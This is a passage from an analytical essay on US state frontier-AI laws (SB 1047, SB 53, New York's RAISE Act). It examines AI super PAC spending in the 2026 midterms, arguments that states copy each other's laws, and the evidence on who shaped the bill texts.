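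Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. The result is hard to read as a verdict on the RAISE Act because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The spending may even have helped the cause it was meant to hurt. Bores said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that cryptocurrency and AI committees together spent $250 million, and that most of their spending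 on competitive races backed losing candidates.

Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most Republicans backed by either network lost, in an election that went badly for Republicans generally. Preemption, Leading the Future's main goal, disappeared from the House bills published two weeks later, which the change of majority is enough to explain.

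It is also uncertain whether this was a backlash against failed bills. Leading the Future appeared almost a year after the SB 1047 veto but only weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state laws. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, and SB 53 was advancing in California. Donors who wanted to stop state regulation had more urgent reasons to act than a bill that had already been vetoed. Andreessen Horowitz's involvement in both fights suggests continuity, but the firm's interests alone could explain why it took part in both.

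The $8 million spent against Bores might deter other state legislators from introducing similar bills. This would be the spending's most important effect, but it would not appear in election results, and nobody would record a legislator's decision not to introduce a bill. However, Illinois passed a stricter law than California's during the campaign against Bores.

### Do bad ideas spread?

R Street, a think tank that favors light regulation, argues in *AI Policy Contagion* that state AI laws look alike because states are copying badly designed rules before anyone has seen how they work. Its best example is Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by algorithms, which is not a frontier AI law. Colorado passed it despite the governor's misgivings, then spent the next two years delaying it and trying to cut it back. Legislators in other states promoted the same model anyway.

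R Street also counts the spread of frontier laws from California to New York as contagion, but offers no comparable evidence of regret in that case. It objects that states lack the information and security clearances to judge catastrophic risks, an objection that would apply as much to California's law as to New York's.

The point about copying too early is stronger, because Hochul agreed to adopt California's text before SB 53 had taken effect, so New York could not have learned from its results. New York and Illinois both copied SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, which has since proved weak because it did not cover the Hugging Face hack. R Street, however, opposes such laws for being too strict, not for spreading weak provisions.

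Supporters of the bills reply that copying prevents the confusion that critics describe. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so matching laws amount to a national standard. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the RAISE Act's alignment with California for reducing the "patchwork". The patchwork complaint is more convincing on other subjects. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) describes several competing approaches to algorithmic pricing and to AI transparency, and too many substantive bills for one person to follow.

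Bores replied differently, arguing that later states can improve on the laws they copy. He said New York's changes proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The Illinois audit supports his argument. The dispute is about which laws states should copy, since R Street itself recommends that they adopt model bills from ALEC, including a "right to compute" law that began in Montana and has reached at least four other legislatures.

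### What private talks leave unknown

The case that SB 1047 changed company policy is weak on most of the five conditions for influence. The bill came before many of the policies, but after Anthropic's. The xAI figures are distinctive and don't match those in SB 1047. No company has said it wrote a voluntary policy because of the bill. The Seoul commitments are a common source for the policies, and would probably have produced most of the same documents without the bill. SB 1047 influenced companies more clearly through SB 53, which they had to obey.

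There is better evidence that companies' objections to SB 1047 shaped SB 53. Anthropic's letter predated SB 53, four of its refused requests later became law, and legislative staff wrote that the September 2025 amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. But other companies were also talking to Wiener's office and could have asked for the same changes in private.

The public record in New York is incomplete. Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal "nearly verbatim" to SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and a requirement to describe safety measures in "detail". State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the act's other sponsor, said that technology and venture capital interests had been trying to "literally write their own AI safety laws for us". That may be true,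 but the published texts don't record who suggested California's wording to the governor, or whether Hochul's staff found it themselves. The sponsors also claimed in the New York State Senate announcement that the act passed despite millions in lobbying. This is equally hard to check, because they had an interest in describing a compromise as a victory.

Advocates on the other side also work across states. Dougherty names Scott Wisor of Secure AI among the people who helped shape the Illinois bill. The Secure AI Project also cosponsored SB 53, so the same group helped shape both laws and could have reused text from one in the other. Neither state has published the drafts that would show which clauses the group proposed.

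Spending is even harder to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges broke federal disclosure rules. Even complete spending records would show only who paid for a campaign, not what lobbyists asked legislators to delete. Dated drafts and correspondence could show that, but most of the federal material made public so far comes from a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.
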